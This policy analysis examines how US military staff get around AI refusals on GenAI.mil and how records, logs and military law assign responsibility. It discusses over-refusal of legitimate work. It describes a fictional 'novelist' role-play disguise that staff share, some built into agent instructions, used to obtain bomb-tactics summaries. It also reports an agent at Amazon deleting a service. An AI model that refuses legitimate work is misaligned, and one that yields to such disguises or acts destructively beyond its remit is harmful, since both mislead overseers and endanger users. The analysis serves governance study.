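Weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions come under the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). According to a commentary from AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and electronics, the directive requires testing after every software modification. The commentary recommends that the Pentagon drop this requirement on the grounds that it slows down software that could otherwise keep learning, and so puts the United States at a disadvantage against China. The delay is a real drawback, but if modified software is not tested, the evidence that the weapon is safe applies only to the earlier version.

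The directive does not cover a staff assistant that produces written summaries, but this could become less clear as AI moves closer to targeting. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system. If the Pentagon took that view, replacing a language model inside such software might trigger the directive's tests. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update the directive. In late July, Just Security described the update as pending, and no new text seems to have appeared since.

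For most other AI, the department's leaders want changes to arrive faster. The January 2026 AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) sets a target of deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release. It requires officials to remove "blockers" in areas including authorisations to operate and testing, and it creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

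Fast changes are compatible with configuration control as long as someone assesses and records each one, but the target leaves little time for this. If each of the three suppliers on GenAI.mil released a new model every two months, the platform would have 18 model changes a year, or about one every three weeks. These changes would also put pressure on the baseline, but unlike with workarounds, officials know when they have replaced a model and can go back and test it.

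### What each workaround changes

Rewording a refused prompt doesn't change any of the listed components, but it can break an approved procedure where one exists. Most staff requests have no approved wording, but a headquarters might test a fixed prompt for its daily threat summary and tell staff to use it. An officer who gets a refusal and improvises a new prompt has then departed from that procedure, and the summary may no longer be comparable with the previous day's.

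A disguised prompt that one officer uses once has little effect on the configuration baseline, but it becomes a problem when it works and the officer shares it. GenAI.mil makes sharing easy. In DefenseScoop's *Improved but incomplete*, Silas Schaeffer, a contractor who uses the platform, explains that people can share a snapshot of a chat's prompts and history. He found this helpful for passing along a useful query, and it would work just as well for a query that opens with a false story about a novelist to avoid a refusal.

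After a few months, a whole staff section might start every request for a summary of bomb-making tactics with the same two lines about the novelist. Newcomers learn them on their first day. The officer who wrote them has moved to another post, and nobody remembers whether they prevent a refusal or are just a habit. The lines have become standard procedure with no recorded author, date or reviewer, and nobody has checked whether they make the summaries worse.

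The platform's administrators depend on users to tell them when something doesn't work, so that someone can propose a change, such as a better system prompt. If everyone in a section shares a way of disguising a request to avoid a refusal, nobody has much reason to report the refusal, and the next section runs into the same one.

An outside tool adds a component that no inventory lists, which makes it hard to find later, as the services learned when they searched individual machines for DeepSeek's code. Even approved components can be hard to trace. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* reports that, while the Pentagon was threatening to drop Claude, it was apparently asking its commands how much they used Anthropic's products. If officials had to ask commands about a model the Pentagon had bought, they have little chance of finding every private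 subscription.

A downloaded model replaces the component that determines most of an AI system's behavior. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that black-box AI components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios. A model that the department has never tested therefore has unknown performance in every scenario.

Copies may also differ between units. Two units might both say they run a refusal-reduced version of EdgeRunner 20B, but the altered versions that FitzGerald and colleagues tested differed widely in accuracy. People often compress a model to fit it on a laptop, which can also change its answers. If the two units' summaries of the same reports disagree, their headquarters may not be able to tell whether the prompts or the models caused the difference.

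One advantage of local models is that their parameters stay the same until someone replaces or alters the file, whereas a supplier may update a model it hosts. A unit can also compute a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if any part of the file does, and use it to confirm that every laptop has the same copy. An open-weight model that the department had approved and fingerprinted could therefore be under tighter control than a commercial service. The officer's private copy could be just as stable, but the department would have no record to compare it with.

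### User-built agents

Staff also have official permission to change how GenAI.mil behaves. In March 2026 the platform added Agent Designer, a Google tool for building AI agents by describing them in ordinary language. Schaeffer, who made an agent that wrote a brief on personnel recovery news every morning, says the tool is largely a way to build custom chatbots. The user writes instructions, uploads reference documents and sets prompts. The instructions work much like a system prompt, which would normally be under configuration control if the platform's administrators had written it.

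Users adopted the tool quickly. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google, reports over 40,000 agents in the first week and more than half a million since. It adds that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, had expected a handful. Google has an interest in large numbers, but the official counts are consistent with them. A Pentagon official cited over 103,000 agents by mid-April, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026), and CDAO reported "hundreds of thousands" in June.

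Many of these agents probably get little use. In mid-April, users were running about 180,000 agent sessions a week (a session is one person using one agent once), or fewer than two per agent. A popular agent may account for thousands of sessions, so a large share of the rest must have gone unused. An abandoned agent does little harm, so the total number of agents overstates the control problem. A count of the agents that have become part of a team's regular work would be more useful, but nobody has published one.

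It is also unclear who reviews these agents. CDAO releases some agents of its own, but a senior official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) said approvingly that staff were "innovating on their own". When Breaking Defense looked into safeguards, one official cited the platform's authorisation at Impact Level 5, and another praised a test team working out how to evaluate AI workflows. Neither mentioned anyone who checks individual agents.

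The authorisation covers the platform's security for handling sensitive data. It can't show that a clerk's instructions for calculating travel allowances are correct, just as approving Excel can't show that a particular spreadsheet has the right formulas. Training is another possible safeguard, but DefenseScoop reported that only 50,000 people had signed up for it by June. That is about 3% of the 1.6 million who had used the platform by then.

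Checking every agent would be a poor use of time. Reviewing half a million agents at 15 minutes each would take 125,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for more than 60 people, and many of the agents would have changed before the reviewers finished.

The department invited people to build agents, so an agent is not itself a workaround, but it becomes one if its author hides a false story in the instructions to get past refusals. Suppose our officer builds a "threat summary" agent and tells it that every request comes from a novelist. Colleagues could type honest questions without knowing that the model was working from that story. The agent would spread the disguise further than a tip between friends, but a reviewer could find and correct it more easily because the instructions are written down on the department's own platform.

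Technical limits have also kept the risks down. When Schaeffer wrote, his agent could draw only on public sources and uploaded files and could not email its brief to anyone. Authors also had to add each colleague individually, which was inconvenient but unintentionally slowed the spread of unreviewed agents. Breaking Defense contrasts the Pentagon's safeguards with an incident at Amazon, where an agent with more freedom reportedly deleted a software service to rebuild it and caused a 13-hour outage.

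These limits may not last. In its notice *Launch of Agent Designer*, the Department of War promised agents that teams could share "for immediate deployment", and Emil Michael told Bloomberg that agents would move to classified and top-secret networks after the unclassified ones. ChatGPT Mil has since added its own version, custom GPTs. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that these can handle repeated tasks such as filling out travel forms. The department seems to have noticed the problem. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*, reports that Stanley is looking at how to change the department's approach to integrating agents and mapping the workflows they belong to. Such a map could become the inventory that the platform seems to lack.

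### When the model changes

People who use a model every day learn how to get good results from it. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* describes operators who had learned by trial and error which prompts worked badly with Claude and which answers needed checking. A source close to Palantir, the company that hosted Claude on classified networks, said that swapping the model was simple, but the habits and workflows people had built around it were harder to replace.

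Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. The heaviest users, with the most customised workflows, were the most exposed. This is an informed prediction, but the problem would affect many people if she is right. According to Harper, James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told a conference in September 2026 that about half a million personnel seem to use generative AI almost every day.

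The same applies to a prompt that someone has tuned to get past a refusal. Models differ greatly in what they refuse, as the veterans' questions showed, and there is no reason to expect a trick that works on one version of Gemini to work on the next, let alone on Grok. If the new model refuses, the officer at least finds out at once. It is worse if the model responds to the prompt but follows the story about the novelist more closely than the old one did and adds a dramatic detail that was in none of the reports, because the summary would look much the same as before and the error would be hard to notice.

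An update may also remove the refusal that the disguise was meant to avoid. A section that still opened every request with the novelist disguise would then be worsening its prompts for no benefit. Nobody would think to try removing it, because nobody had written down why it was there.

When the department replaces an approved model, it can plan for some of the disruption. Sources told Defense One that replacing Claude would mean reconfiguring the data that went into it and checking that the new models worked as expected. Their estimates for restoring the lost capability ranged from three months to a year or longer. The people doing that work start from a list of known uses. A disguised prompt in one section's shared chat isn't on that list, so nobody checks it when the model changes.

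### Where to draw the line

A strong objection to controlling prompts is that it would make a general-purpose assistant useless. GenAI.mil received 57 million prompts in its first 24 weeks, or about 340,000 a day, far too many for anyone to approve in advance. The main attraction of such a tool is also that an officer can ask something nobody anticipated. Slow approval could even produce more workarounds, because an officer who had to wait months for a new prompt would use something else. Kahn called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that installing Microsoft Office can take months.

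But the objection applies only to controlling every prompt. An organisation can leave one-off questions alone and still track the instructions that other people depend on. A workable boundary might look like this.

| Item | Control |
| --- | --- |
| A one-off prompt, including an honest rewording | None beyond the platform's normal log |
| An agent or saved prompt that one person uses for drafts | None, as long as that person checks the drafts |
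| An agent or saved prompt that a team uses for regular work | A named owner, a stated purpose, a saved version and a few test cases |
| An agent that can send messages or alter records | The same, plus approval before use |
| A model on a local machine | Its source, fingerprint and any alterations on record, and formal acceptance of the risk |

The platform's own model, system prompt, filter and shared documents would stay under control throughout, and the stricter rules for weapons would still apply.

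Most of the effort would go into the third row. The owner of the threat-summary prompt might save five old sets of reports, each with a summary that an analyst had checked. Whenever the model changed, the owner would run the prompt on all five sets and compare the results with the saved summaries. If each test took 20 minutes, 18 model changes a year would take six hours, which is reasonable for a summary that a headquarters reads every day but excessive for one that it reads twice a year. Five cases would miss rare errors, but they would show whether the new model had started to refuse or to write very differently.

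The hard part is deciding when a prompt has passed from personal to team use, since people share things gradually. The platform could help by requiring an owner and a stated purpose once, say, ten people had used an agent. This count would miss prompts that colleagues copy from an email, and it would miss the novelist disguise if staff told one another about it. Requiring a true statement of purpose would at least keep disguises out of the reviewed set. Officers who relied on a disguise would then have a reason to report the refusal and ask for a proper fix, provided they wouldn't get into trouble for having used it.

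## What record remains, and who is responsible for the result?

Whether anyone is held responsible for a workaround depends partly on what an investigator can prove. Formally, the user is usually responsible for the finished work, whichever tool produced it. But evidence gets scarcer as the user moves away from the approved platform, and a model on a private laptop may leave no record the department can find. No public investigation has dealt with a workaround after an AI refusal. The closest precedent is an inspector general's report on Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's use of Signal, a commercial messaging app.

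### Tracing a mistake in a briefing

Suppose our officer's briefing states that the enemy group no longer hides bombs in culverts, the drains that run under roads. No source report supports this. A patrol stops checking culverts, a bomb in one injures two soldiers, and an investigator wants to know where the sentence came from.

The briefing may not show that a model was used. The officer pasted in the model's summary, cut it by half and changed some of the wording. A colleague put three of the sentences on a slide, and a higher headquarters copied the one about culverts into its daily report. Ordinary text carries no visible mark of the model that wrote it, and by the second copy the officer's name is missing too.

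Labels would help keep a record of AI use. The Marine Corps (2024) requires its members to label any document they create wholly or partly with generative AI, though it leaves them to judge when to add a citation. The Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, a plain-language guide for Marines, also recommends keeping documentation of official products that AI helped create. But a label such as "AI-assisted" doesn't identify the model or the prompt, and someone who got the text from a private chatbot has an obvious reason to leave it off.

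Apart from the briefing, what the investigator can recover depends on the workaround.

| Workaround | Left on the approved platform | Left elsewhere | Hardest thing to establish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewording the request | The refusal, the new request and the answer, if the platform keeps the text | Nothing | Whether the officer checked the answer |
| Role-play or other disguise | The same, with a false purpose | Nothing | What the officer wanted the answer for |
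| Moving to an unapproved tool | The refusal | Chat history held by an outside company | What the officer pasted in |
| Running an open-weight or refusal-reduced model | The refusal | Files on the officer's machine, if they still exist | Which model wrote the answer |

An honest rewording is the easiest workaround to investigate. With the full text, the investigator can see whether the claim about culverts came from the model or from the officer's editing. Rerunning the prompt is a poor substitute for the saved answer because the model may reply differently each time.

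With a private chatbot, the investigator can ask the officer to hand over the conversation. If the officer declines, getting it from the company may take a warrant or other legal process, and the officer may have deleted it by then. Strangers might see the conversation even if the department can't obtain it. DeLaCerda's *Large Language Models*, an article for military lawyers, reports that researchers found a security gap at DeepSeek that exposed more than a million records, including users' prompts.

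An offline model may still leave evidence on the laptop. Some programs for running models save conversations to disk, and the model itself is a large file that someone had to download. A forensic examiner with the laptop might learn a lot. But the officer can erase all of it, and no company or administrator has a second copy.

### What does GenAI.mil log?

The department doesn't appear to have published what GenAI.mil logs, how long it keeps the logs or who can read them. The Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026), the order that introduced the platform to Marines, mentions "persistent chat histories" but not logging or retention. Chat histories are mainly for users' benefit, and if users can delete theirs, an investigator would need a separate audit log that users can't change or delete. DefenseScoop sent detailed questions to the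 Pentagon office responsible for the platform soon after it opened and had received no answers when it published its article.

Similar government platforms do keep logs. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) told users of the now-retired chatbot that all their interactions were "logged, and audited". Users also had to consent to monitoring for purposes including misconduct investigations. The *Rules of Behavior* for USAi, a civilian federal AI service, state that all inputs and outputs are subject to logging and audit.

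GenAI.mil almost certainly keeps some logs, since logging is a standard security control for federal systems. But a security log can show that an officer sent a prompt at 14:02 without recording the prompt's text. The department's public tally of 57 million prompts by late May shows that it can count prompts, but not whether it keeps their text.

A record of everything the workforce has asked would be extremely valuable to a foreign intelligence service, so security is a harder problem than storage space, which is unlikely to be an obstacle. At 10 kilobytes per exchange, or roughly 1,500 words, the text of 57 million exchanges would take up 570 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Uploaded documents would add much more.

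### Are prompts federal records?

Some AI materials are federal records, but an agency can often lawfully discard the ones that an investigator would most want. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (August 2026) explains that material from an AI platform is a federal record only if it is worth preserving as evidence of the agency's business or for the information it contains. A prompt is likely to qualify if someone saves it in an agency system and either circulates it or uses it for official purposes beyond personal convenience.

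The officer's finished briefing is a record. The model's summary probably is too, if the officer saved it on a government system and used it. But the summary and the prompt behind it may count as "intermediary" records, which the National Archives allows agencies to destroy once the later document exists. The refused request is the least likely to count as a record, because the guidance lists results that an agency never acts on as probable non-records. The department could therefore keep the briefing and delete everything that explains how the officer wrote it without breaking records law.

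Under the same guidance, keeping an audit log inside an AI system doesn't make it a federal record, but capturing it for an investigation does. If the platform deletes its logs after 90 days, an investigator who arrives later can't capture the deleted ones.

Text in a private ChatGPT or Claude account may not be a record unless someone downloads it or otherwise captures it in an agency system for official use. An officer who pastes an answer into a briefing captures the answer but not the prompt. Software can also be a record when an agency significantly modifies a commercial product. A unit that altered an open-weight model to refuse less might therefore have to preserve the model, while an officer who downloaded a stranger's altered version probably would not.

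The Department of the Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025) sets a stricter rule, requiring the people who run AI systems to retain all user interactions, including prompts, as official records. They must also work out which parts of each exchange qualify as records, which would be unnecessary if everything did. If the memo does require them to keep everything, the refused request would survive. But the memo predates GenAI.mil and applies to Army organisations, so it may not bind the Pentagon office that runs the platform.

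Under the National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies*, any AI-generated content that a government agency creates or receives counts as an official record.

### How a complete log can mislead

If GenAI.mil keeps a full log and the officer disguised the request as a scene for a thriller, the investigator will find a prompt in which a veteran explains to a recruit how a fictional group hides its bombs. The log will be a complete and accurate record of the exchange, but the purpose the officer gave in it will be false.

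In the National Archives' example of an audit log becoming a record, a security department suspects an employee of using resources inappropriately. A conscientious officer who seems to be writing a novel on a government system would fit that description well. The department could also make the opposite mistake, because someone who wanted the information for a bad purpose could leave exactly the same log.

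Timing may show that a user disguised a refused request as fiction. For example, a refused request about an enemy's tactics at 14:02, followed by a request for a thriller at 14:04, is strong evidence that the user reworded the first request. The refused request is therefore an important record, even though it is the one agencies have the least reason to keep.

That clue disappears once a section routinely disguises its requests, because newcomers use the false story from the start and the log never contains an honest version. If the story is in an agent's instructions, the investigator would also need a copy of the instructions in use that day.

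A log of prompts also cannot show whether the officer compared the summary with the source reports, which may be the most important fact in the case for the two injured soldiers.

One of the Department of Defense's five ethical principles for AI is that its systems should be "traceable". This means that relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it operates, including through auditable methods, data sources and documentation. The principle concerns how the department develops and deploys AI, so an approved platform could satisfy it even if nobody could trace a particular sentence in a briefing. A private model does not satisfy even this principle, because nobody in the department knows how its maker altered it.

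Applying the principles also takes staff, and by February 2026 the Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

### The user and Article 92

The Marine Corps order on GenAI.mil makes the user accountable for any product that comes from the system, so the officer must answer questions about the briefing. To punish the officer, however, a prosecutor has to prove an offence.

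The most likely charge falls under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces. The article, reproduced in OpenJurist's *10 USC 892*, covers three offences. The Department of Defense's Manual for Courts-Martial lists what a prosecutor must prove for each, and what the accused must have known differs by offence.

| Offence | What the accused must have known | Possible example |
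| --- | --- | --- |
| Violating a lawful general order or regulation | No knowledge required | Putting controlled information into a private chatbot, if an enforceable regulation forbids it |
| Disobeying another lawful order | That the order existed | Using the chatbot after a commander told the unit not to |
| Dereliction of duty | The duty, or enough that the accused reasonably should have known of it | Passing on an AI summary without checking it |

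The second offence requires an order from a member of the armed forces, so a model's refusal does not count. Evading the refusal, even deliberately, is therefore not disobedience in itself.

Moving to a private chatbot is the riskiest workaround for the officer. DeLaCerda notes that a Pentagon instruction restricts work with controlled unclassified information to the department's own systems and those of approved contractors. If the source reports fall into that category, pasting them into a private account breaks the rule even if the summary is accurate. A prosecutor would still have to show that a court-martial can enforce the rule, since regulations that only offer guidance may not be enforceable.

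If the officer stayed on GenAI.mil and only reworded or disguised the request, the case against them would probably have to rest on dereliction. The Marine Corps instructs users to "distrust and verify" all AI output before using it, so a Marine who passed on the sentence about culverts unchecked would have neglected a known duty, whether or not the model had first refused.

Article 92 applies only to people under military law. Civilian employees would normally face workplace discipline instead, and a contractor's employer might lose business.

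### The commander

A commander can share the user's guilt. Under Article 77 of the same code, anyone who commands or procures an offence is legally treated as having committed it, according to the Department of Defense manual. A commander who said "use your own laptop, I need it by six" could be as guilty as the officer if using the laptop was an offence.

Ignorance may not protect a commander either, although "should have known" means different things in a dereliction case and under international law. In a dereliction case, it concerns the commander's own duties. Marine commands must track the AI tools they use, for example, so a commander who never tried to find out what the staff were using may have neglected that duty. The international rule covers crimes committed by subordinates. Article 86 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions makes superiors responsible if they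 knew of a subordinate's breach, or had information that should have led them to that conclusion, and did not do what they feasibly could to stop or punish it. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own law has recognised command responsibility since the trial of General Yamashita after the Second World War. Command responsibility would seldom apply to a workaround, because an inaccurate briefing is not a war crime.

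The inspector general has also traced the use of unapproved tools to commands that failed to provide approved ones. In 2024 the office reported that US Air Force personnel in Romania had sent official information about equipment for Ukraine over personal devices and unapproved messaging systems. It attributed this to their command, which had given them neither specific guidance on classification nor the equipment to do the job on approved platforms. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) later summarised the report's three recommendations, all of which were for the command. An officer whose approved assistant refused routine work could similarly argue that the command was responsible, particularly after reporting the refusals and getting no help.

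### The state and the supplier

A state's responsibility doesn't change when an officer works around an AI refusal, even by using an unapproved chatbot. Under Article 3 of the 1907 Hague Convention IV, which binds the United States, a party to a war is responsible for all acts of the members of its armed forces. The UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility attribute an official's conduct to the state even when the official exceeded their authority or disobeyed instructions.

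There must still be a violation of the law of armed conflict, and the culvert error is not one, because it endangered the army's own troops. If the summary had instead wrongly identified a school as a bomb workshop and someone had then attacked it, investigators would ask whether the planners had done what was feasible to verify the target. An unchecked summary that a model wrote as fiction would be poor evidence that they had. Missing records could hurt the state here too, because it might be unable to prove the precautions its forces did take.

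The supplier cannot discipline the officer, but if the officer broke its usage policy, it could suspend the service or complain to the department under the contract. If someone sued over the result, the supplier could also cite the disguise as misuse. The injured party might reply that jailbreaks are so well known that a careful supplier would have planned for them.

US courts have long shielded military contractors from some design-defect claims when the government approved reasonably precise specifications and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew of. It is unsettled how far this defense protects the maker of a language model. The defense would apply more readily to a model that the department had ordered with fewer refusals than to a commercial model whose refusals an officer had bypassed with a misleading prompt.

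An officer who works around a refusal may also not be violating any usage policy. GAO reports that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for models free of usage-policy constraints that might limit lawful military applications. Where the department has obtained such terms, an officer who gets around the refusal of a lawful request evades only the model's training. If the model is open-weight, its maker may never learn that the officer used it.

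### Does evading a refusal blur responsibility or sharpen it?

Some would argue that workarounds spread responsibility among so many people that nobody can be held to account. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this general difficulty the problem of many hands. In the case of the sentence about culverts, a developer trained the model to refuse, an officer who has since left invented the novelist, a newcomer copied the lines, a colleague made the slide and a headquarters repeated it. Each of them can say that someone else should have caught the mistake.

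This argument fully succeeds only if no rule assigns the result to a particular person and nobody can reconstruct who did what. Such a rule exists, at least for Marines, who are accountable for what they produce with GenAI.mil. Reconstructing who did what is much harder, for the reasons already given. The argument is therefore more convincing about the lack of evidence than about the lack of a rule.

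Others would say that deliberately evading a refusal makes the user's responsibility clearer. An officer who gets a plausible but wrong answer from an approved tool can blame the tool. That excuse is weaker if the officer pretended to be a novelist to get the answer, because the officer chose to do so and knew the model was responding to a request for fiction.

That argument requires the prosecutor to prove that the officer saw a refusal and told the story to get around it. A message to a colleague recommending "the novelist trick" would be good evidence. The disguised prompt alone might not be, because some officers do write thrillers.

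The officer's knowledge must also relate to the harm. A safety refusal is a sign that the developer considers the subject dangerous, not that an answer would be inaccurate, so evading the refusal does not prove that the officer expected a false statement about culverts. The fictional frame is stronger evidence against the officer than the refusal, because anyone who asks for a thriller should expect invented details. An officer who reworded the request honestly has not shown bad faith, and the added explanation may count as evidence of care.

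This makes the officer who invented the disguise much more blameworthy than a newcomer who never saw a refusal and thought the lines were the section's approved method. But there may be no record of who invented the disguise. Responsibility is then hard to assign, although the newcomer still had a duty to check the summary.

The most deliberate evasions are also likely to be the hardest to prove. Setting up a refusal-reduced model on a private laptop takes more planning than adding two lines to a prompt, but it can leave the department with no record except the original refusal.

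### The inspector general's report on Hegseth and Signal

The Signal case shows how the Pentagon handled a senior official, Hegseth, who did official business on an unapproved tool. The tool was a messaging app, not AI, and Hegseth was not working around a refusal.

On 15 March 2025, two to four hours before American strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen, Hegseth sent the types of aircraft and the timing of the attacks to a Signal group from his personal phone. The group had 19 members, including the journalist who later revealed it. The DoD Office of Inspector General concluded in its report that December that he had broken a department instruction against using personal devices for official business and unapproved apps for nonpublic information. Some of the details matched an email classified as secret, but as defense secretary he had the authority to decide that they needed no classification,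 which our officer would not have.

He also had less excuse than the personnel in Romania, because he was in a secure facility at his home that day and had several approved ways to reach the other officials.

The inspector general had trouble getting the messages and had to rely on the version that *The Atlantic* had published. Federal law requires officials who create a record on a private messaging account to forward a complete copy to an official account within 20 days, and Hegseth and his office had not done so. The chat's settings had automatically deleted some messages before anyone took screenshots on 27 March. Hegseth provided a written statement but declined an interview, and the department would not hand over his phone. It also refused to share a fuller transcript that it had received from the White House, saying that it had not created the transcript.

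It was probably not an isolated lapse. News From The States reported that eight officials told investigators Hegseth had created several Signal groups in which he and others allegedly discussed official business.

The report led to few consequences. Its only recommendation was for the military command that ran the strikes to review how it marked classified emails, and this recommendation had been closed by the time the report was published. The inspector general made no recommendation about Hegseth because it saw his use of Signal as one instance of a department-wide problem, and it pointed to a companion report that recommended better training for senior officials. Hegseth's spokesman called the result a "TOTAL exoneration", but Defense One (2025) noted that the report had not found this. Hegseth was still in office the next month, when he issued the department's AI strategy.

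The case is a problem for both arguments about responsibility. Responsibility should have been easy to assign, because there was a clear breach of the rules and one identifiable user, who confirmed in writing that he had sent the message. But the case ended in general advice about training because so many other people had done similar things. If workarounds to AI refusals became common, an inspector could treat them the same way.

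A junior officer may not be treated as leniently as Hegseth. He is a civilian, so Article 92 does not apply to him. The law on private messaging accounts makes an intentional violation grounds for discipline, but the official's supervisor decides whether one occurred, and Hegseth's supervisor is presumably the president. By contrast, the chief responsible for USS Manchester's hidden network lost rank at a court-martial.

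The 20-day rule may not cover a private chatbot, because the statute defines electronic messages as those used for communication between individuals, and a conversation with a model has only one individual in it. The evidence is also easier to lose, since no other person in the chat can keep a copy. The inspector general could read Hegseth's deleted messages because another person in the group had kept them.

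## What are armed forces and AI companies doing about it, and does it work?

Most of the effort so far has gone into making approved models refuse less and unapproved ones harder to reach. Neither the Pentagon nor its suppliers have published a count of workarounds before and after any of these steps, so the case for each step rests on how it works and on scattered incidents.

| Response | What it changes | Evidence so far | Main side effect |
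| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suppliers reduce refusals | The approved model | Suppliers' statements, without figures | Justified refusals may disappear too |
| Specialised military models | Which model staff use | Tests by the company that sells them | Possible loss of accuracy |
| Bans, blocks and monitoring | Access to other tools | Mixed results from bans on DeepSeek and Claude | Some use may move out of sight |
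| Reviewed exceptions | What a user can do after a refusal | Examples from related problems | Delay and staff time |

### Claude Gov and OpenAI's safeguards

Anthropic was advertising fewer refusals well before its dispute with the Pentagon. In June 2025 it introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies that work on classified networks. Anthropic used feedback from government customers to build them, and says they "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and went through the same safety testing as its other models.

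Removing this kind of refusal is easy to justify. A public chatbot that receives a page marked "secret" has good reason to treat it as a leak. On a classified network, nearly every page has such a marking, so the same caution would make the model useless. Our officer has a different problem, because the subject of bomb-making triggers the refusal, however the reports are marked. Anthropic also claims that Claude Gov understands defence documents better, which might help, but its announcement gives no refusal rates.

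The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that restrictions built into Claude had stopped it "on more than one occasion" from doing what government users asked. This is the firmest public confirmation that government users meet refusals outside laboratory tests. It doesn't show how often this happens, and the users may not have been military or using Claude Gov.

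OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it keeps full control of its "safety stack", the safeguards it runs with the model, and won't supply "guardrails off" models or ones without safety training. It deploys only through the cloud, where it can run and update classifiers (programs that sort permitted requests from forbidden ones). Engineers with security clearances help the government use the system. OpenAI also says that other AI companies have reduced or removed their guardrails for national security customers and rely mainly on usage policies. It doesn't name those companies, and it was competing with them for the same work.

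A classifier update can change what staff may ask without a decision by anyone in the department, so a request that worked on Monday could fail on Friday. The department can record each update and rerun its tests if OpenAI tells it about the update, but the published terms do not mention such notice.

### The "minimal refusal rates" document

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a contract document that the outlet obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The document is version "P00003" of a 2025 agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. It requires OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". It doesn't specify which requests the models should stop refusing.

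The parties have given conflicting accounts of whether OpenAI agreed to this. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed documents, and none of the files it received is marked as a draft. Both sides signed a separate paper on 6 February 2026 indicating that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of an expanded P00003. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon initially confirmed that the document with the refusal clause was the signed and executed version.

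Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard that confirmation because the department needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant in the Pentagon's research and engineering office, said the document might be a draft but that he was unsure what it was. He promised a full explanation, then stopped replying. Days later the lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

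OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, said the company had never agreed to language requiring minimal refusal rates. He said that the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the department, and that the department agreed to remove the wording after OpenAI rejected it. Jacob Bliss, a Pentagon spokesman, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

Evans ruled out any past agreement, while Bliss spoke only of active contracts, so Bliss's statement would still be true if the clause had once been in force and a later version had replaced it. The executed contract would show who is right, but neither side gave it to The Intercept. OpenAI's classified agreement of 27 February has a section with the same heading about mission models, but its text is entirely blacked out.

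Even OpenAI says the department proposed the wording, so the department almost certainly wanted models that rarely refuse, whatever OpenAI agreed to.

### Fewer refusals, or fewer mistaken ones?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that minimal refusal probably meant "little or no safeguards on the model being used". She may be right, but a model could also refuse less often because it has become better at recognising legitimate work.

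Suppose staff send a model a million requests, of which 100 are improper, such as a request to track a political opponent. If the model refuses 90% of the improper requests and 1% of the legitimate ones, it will refuse about 10,000 requests, more than 99% of them legitimate. The table compares two ways to reduce mistaken refusals by 90%.

| Model | Legitimate requests refused | Improper requests refused | Share of refusals that are justified |
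| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| Retrained to recognise legitimate work | 1,000 | 90 | 8.3% |
| Retrained to refuse everything less often | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |

Both retrained models refuse about 0.1% of all requests, so either could satisfy a contract that asked only for a minimal refusal rate. But one answers 81 more improper requests than the other. A better contract would set separate targets for answering legitimate requests and refusing improper ones. The department would then have to write down what it considers improper, which is harder than asking for a low refusal rate.

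The first of the retrained models would also make refusals more useful as warnings. When only one refusal in 100 is justified, staff learn to reword the prompt without thinking about why the model refused. If one in 12 were justified, they would have somewhat more reason to stop.

I think the check that refusals provide is easy to overrate.

A determined user can often get past a refusal, as the public chat logs showed, so refusals mainly stop people who are careless or already uneasy. They could still matter to a junior officer who doubts an order, because a refusal is a reason to ask someone senior. Refusals also leave a trace that an inspector can find more easily than ordinary answers, for example if 40 people at one headquarters ask for help tracking American protesters.

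On balance, fewer refusals are better when personnel ask for a summary of bomb-making tactics. The request is legitimate, and personnel who are refused will likely give a false purpose in the prompt or use a private tool with no official log. The case for fewer refusals is much weaker when a request's legality is in doubt, since a refusal may be the only objection anyone raises before the work is finished.

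### Models built for military questions

Armed forces can also adopt a model that its maker trained for military work. EdgeRunner sells one such product, WarClaw, an agent that searches databases, interprets intelligence reports and drafts briefings. According to Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war*, the company trains its models on selected military data with help from former operators, and the models can run without an internet connection. EdgeRunner has contracts or research agreements with US Special Operations Command and the Army school that trains special forces. It is also working with the Navy to put its software on submarines and warships.

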